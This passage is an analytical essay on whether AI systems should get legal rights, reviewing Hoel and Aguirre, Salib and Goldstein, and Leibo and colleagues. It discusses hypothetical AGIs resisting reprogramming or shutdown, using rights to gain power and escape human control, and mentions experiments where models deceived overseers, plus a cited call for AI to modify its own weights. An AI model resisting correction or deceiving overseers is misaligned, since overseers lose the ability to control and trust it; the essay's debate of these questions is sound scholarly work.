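In *The Rights Monster* (2026), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and the physicist Anthony Aguirre argue that lawmakers should deny AI systems almost all rights. Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The title recalls the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary being that enjoys things so much that maximising total happiness would mean giving it everything.

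Hoel and Aguirre consider two routes to personhood. They think an AI system could have the status that humans have only if it had a unified consciousness that lasts over time and includes good and bad experiences. They doubt that current systems are conscious at all. They argue that any consciousness these systems did have would be the wrong kind for personhood, partly because advanced systems increasingly work as swarms.

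The other route is the status that companies have, and here the argument is about consequences:

1. Rights free their holder from other people's control and give it powers to act.
2. AI systems are easy to copy, seem more human than companies do, and can argue for their own rights.
3. Some AI systems would therefore use any limited rights to obtain more.
4. So granting almost any rights to AI systems risks disempowering humans.

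Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, warns that company law could give AI systems a shortcut to legal rights. Companies have acquired many rights over several centuries, including the right to spend money to influence American elections, and an AI system that ran a company could use them all. Hoel expects Delaware's proposal to start this process in 2027.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, for which the history of companies offers mixed evidence. American companies began with rights to property and contracts and later won constitutional rights to free speech, largely by going to court. But they still can't vote in national elections, and governments can dissolve them. Alexander and Simon regard this power as an existing off-switch for any company run by AI.

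That reply is legally sound, but a government must also be willing to use the power. A state that earned much of its revenue from such companies might hesitate, especially if they employed many people and paid for political advertising. Under Delaware's proposal, though, an agent could influence elections only if the company's owner let it spend the money.

Some campaigners want far more than the kind of rights companies have. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* distinguishes "thin" personhood, which mainly covers property, contracts and lawsuits, from "thick" personhood, which adds political rights. It says that UFAIR, a group that campaigns for AI rights, is not asking for the thin version. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that AI systems should have a right to modify their own weights and protection from any interference they have not agreed to.

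These demands show that the pressure Hoel and Aguirre fear is real. But people are making them before any AI system has legal rights, so refusing the first right would not end the pressure and might only deprive campaigners of a precedent.

Hoel and Aguirre also recommend keeping AI systems under human control, registering them, and making their decisions readable in court. All three would be useful even if no AI system ever became a legal person. More unusually, they recommend building "qualiaphobic" systems, with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. That would avoid denying rights to something that deserved them, but only if scientists could tell which designs were incapable of consciousness.

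### Rights as a reason to cooperate

Salib and Goldstein (2026), who also helped devise the A-corp, share this concern for human safety but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they argue that the lack of rights could itself make powerful AI systems dangerous.

Their argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can replace human labour across much of the economy and carry out long-term plans. The definition does not require consciousness. They worry most about systems with "moderate power". Humans could not reliably control such a system, but it could not defeat humanity without serious risk and loss to itself.

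Under current law, an AGI would be its developer's property. If its goals only partly matched the developer's, the developer would gain by reprogramming or replacing it. Either would stop the AGI from pursuing its goals, so it would have a reason to resist, which would give humans a reason to act more forcefully. Threatening it with punishment would achieve little, because a system that already expects deletion has nothing to lose.

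Salib and Goldstein describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. The table illustrates this with a world whose resources are worth 100. War destroys 20 and gives each side an even chance of winning the rest, so each gets 40 on average. These numbers follow an example in their article, and the others in the table are invented.

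| One side's choice | Its payoff if the other side holds back, without trade | Its payoff if the other side holds back, with trade | Its payoff if the other side attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 50 | 150 | 0 |
| Attack | 90 | 90 | 40 |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking, because it gets 90 instead of 50 if the other side holds back and 40 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. Both sides therefore attack and get 40 each, when they could have had 50 each by holding back. With trade, a side that expects peace does better by holding back, because it gets 150 instead of 90.

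Trade doesn't remove the danger, since a side that expects an attack should still attack first. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice for a side that is more than 40% sure the other will do the same. If trade added only 50 to each side's payoff, a side would have to be more than 80% sure, but if trade added 500, 8% would be enough. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to be very large, so they are fairly optimistic.

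They would therefore give AGIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs. An AGI might supply a cure for cancer in return for computing power. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce, and a side that started a war would lose all future deals.

They argue that a simple promise not to switch off the AGI would be less reliable, because humans could break it as soon as they had a better system, and keeping it would benefit the AGI only by disadvantaging humans. They also oppose rights to reproduce, self-improve or have broad privacy, because these could make an AGI suddenly much stronger or prevent humans from knowing how strong it was.

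Salib and Goldstein argue that an AGI could gain from trading with people even if they were worse than it at everything. They give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant needs a full hour but charges only $300. The lawyer saves $200 by hiring the accountant, because half an hour of her own time is worth $500.

An AGI that was short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use its chips for something more valuable. But if it was short of electricity, which people also need, it would do better to take theirs. The argument for peace therefore depends partly on which resource an AGI lacks, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge.

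They also argue that rights would make matters worse if a moderately powerful system used them to become so strong that it neither feared humans nor gained anything by trading with them. This doesn't seem far-fetched, because money buys computing power, which is useful for almost any goal.

Their solution is to combine rights with duties. For example, the law could forbid an AGI to improve itself without human oversight and base the fine on how much a breach helped it escape control, even if nobody had been harmed yet. Such duties would work only if people could detect breaches, and AI companies' monitoring of their own agents already has gaps.

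Another objection is that the law may be irrelevant, because if trade is so valuable, people and AGIs might trade anyway, much as neighbours often settle disputes without a court. Salib and Goldstein reply that judges are unlikely to enforce an AGI's contracts if statutes class the AGI as property, and that companies won't open bank accounts for obsolete models unless the law requires it. They add that granting rights early would require humans to give something up, which would make it a credible sign that they meant to cooperate.

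For that reason, they would rather grant rights too early than too late. They recognise that early rights could be hard to withdraw, but expect people to unite against AI rights after a frightening attack. That may be true of an attack, but it is less reassuring about a slow loss of influence like the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, because there might never be a single event to unite people.

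Alexander and Simon suspect that commercial rights would not be enough for a system whose existence was at stake. They suggest that only a right to continued existence that governments could not take away might make cooperation reliable. Salib and Goldstein consider such promises hard to believe. If each pair is right about the other's proposal, neither proposal would prevent a conflict.

The argument is about future systems, and current evidence supports only parts of it. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which models deceived their overseers or resisted changes to their goals. But owning property or facing a fine would do little to influence an agent whose only goal is to finish its current task. The case for rights becomes stronger if developers build agents with lasting goals that humans can't reliably change, though developers could also choose not to build such agents.

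### Choosing rights one at a time

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes replacing the question of whether an AI system is a person with the question of which rights and duties it is useful to give which systems in which situations. Like Kurki, the paper treats personhood as a bundle, but it puts more emphasis on how freely a society can take the bundle apart. For example, a system could be sued without being able to vote.

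An AI system could earn enough to pay for its own servers and keep running for years after its owner dies. If it then harmed someone, rules about the owner's conduct would be of little use. Maritime law offers a model, because a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay a claim even if the owner is abroad or hidden behind several companies. A court could similarly seize the system's money or stop its software.

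This would help some victims. If the system had $20,000 and did $15,000 of damage, the victim could recover the full amount. But if the system spent its income on servers as soon as it came in, there would be almost nothing to seize. A ship is also valuable and can be in only one port at a time, whereas copies of a program may be running in several countries.

In another of their examples, a family spends decades consulting an AI trained on a dead grandmother's diaries, messages and videos, and comes to feel that they owe it care. The law could protect the AI from deletion without letting it trade or making it liable for anything. Leibo and colleagues compare this with the Whanganui River, whose status reflects its relationship with the Māori.

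Neither example strictly requires personhood. One statute could let courts seize an ownerless program's funds, and another could protect the grandmother's AI as heritage laws protect old buildings. Laws that deny AI personhood would probably allow both statutes, as long as neither called the software a person. That makes the proposal more practical but also suggests that the word "person" adds little.

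Choosing rights for their usefulness leaves open whose purposes they should serve. Slave-owning societies found it useful to deny rights to the people they enslaved. Leibo and colleagues treat moral claims as especially strong social norms, which makes it hard to explain why those societies were wrong rather than merely different from ours. The usual explanation is that enslaved people had interests that mattered whether or not anyone found it useful to protect them.

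### Moral status without power

A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog, while kicking a parked car wrongs only the owner. Power is separate from moral status because it concerns what something does to others. Robodebt's averaging rule harmed hundreds of thousands of people, yet abolishing the rule could not wrong it. Everyone has duties to a newborn baby, even though she has almost no power.

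An AI system's power doesn't determine whether it can be wronged. Software that runs a country's tax office might feel nothing, in which case switching it off could wrong only the people who depend on it. A small experimental model on a disconnected computer can't affect anyone outside the laboratory, but if it could suffer, its suffering would still matter. The gap between AI systems' power and their legal status is therefore not evidence that the law treats them unjustly.

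Forrest's *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* defines sentience in AI as a combination of intelligence, including the ability to solve new problems, and self-awareness. On this definition, a system comes closer to sentience as it becomes more capable. But a system could solve every problem it met without anything feeling good or bad to it, and many people would then see no need to protect it for its own sake.

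*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), a study of how developers train models to deny being conscious, rejects comparisons between AI systems and oppressed human groups because AI systems are rapidly becoming more capable. It argues that the important question is what values people are instilling in entities that will probably become more powerful than humans. It warns that training a model to deny an inner life sets a precedent for more powerful entities to define the minds of weaker ones.

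That is mainly a reason to be careful about how we treat systems that might one day have power over us. It could apply even to a system with no interests, if it copied its developers' behaviour. It would not protect a model that could suffer but would never become powerful.

Power may influence which AI systems get rights. A chatbot with a billion users could argue for its own rights to all of them, whether or not it felt anything, while a model that could suffer might have no way to tell anyone. Legislators who respond to the most persuasive system could therefore protect one that has no interests and overlook one that does.

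Lawmakers could also make the opposite mistake and rule out AI consciousness altogether. AI Frontiers reports that recent bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would declare AI systems non-sentient. Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored the Ohio bill, said that "the ability of a donkey to speak" would not make it human. Speech alone does prove little, but a donkey can suffer without speaking or being human, and a legislature cannot determine by vote whether a machine can suffer.

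### Facts and values

| Disagreement | Fact or value? | What could help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Would property and contracts make capable AI systems cooperate? | Fact | Trials with agents that control real money |
| Would limited rights lead to much wider ones? | Fact | The history of companies, and experience with the first companies run by AI |
| Can AI systems have good or bad experiences? | Fact | Research on consciousness, though scientists may never agree on a test |
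| Should rights belong only to human beings? | Value | Moral argument |
| How much risk should people accept to avoid wronging an AI system? | Value | Moral argument, once people have estimated the risk |

Hoel and Aguirre want to keep humans safe, and so do Salib and Goldstein, so their disagreement is largely about facts. If they knew how a powerful AI system would behave once it owned property, they might well agree on whether to let it own any. A trial could give some agents money and enforceable contracts, and record whether they kept their promises when they stood to gain by breaking them. The results would be only a rough guide to how powerful systems would behave, because a weak agent may keep its promises only while it cannot get away with breaking them.

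Evidence would do less to settle a dispute between Claggett, who holds that only humans are made in God's image, and someone who thinks that any being capable of suffering deserves protection. They could agree that a particular machine was in pain and still disagree about whether it should have rights.

Other disputes combine facts and values. Suppose researchers agree that there is a 5% chance that a model can suffer, and that avoiding the possible suffering would cost its developer $10 million a year. One person may think the money would be better spent on hospitals, while another thinks a 5% chance of causing suffering to millions of copies is unacceptable. More research might change the 5% estimate, but it would not settle how to weigh the possible suffering against the hospitals.
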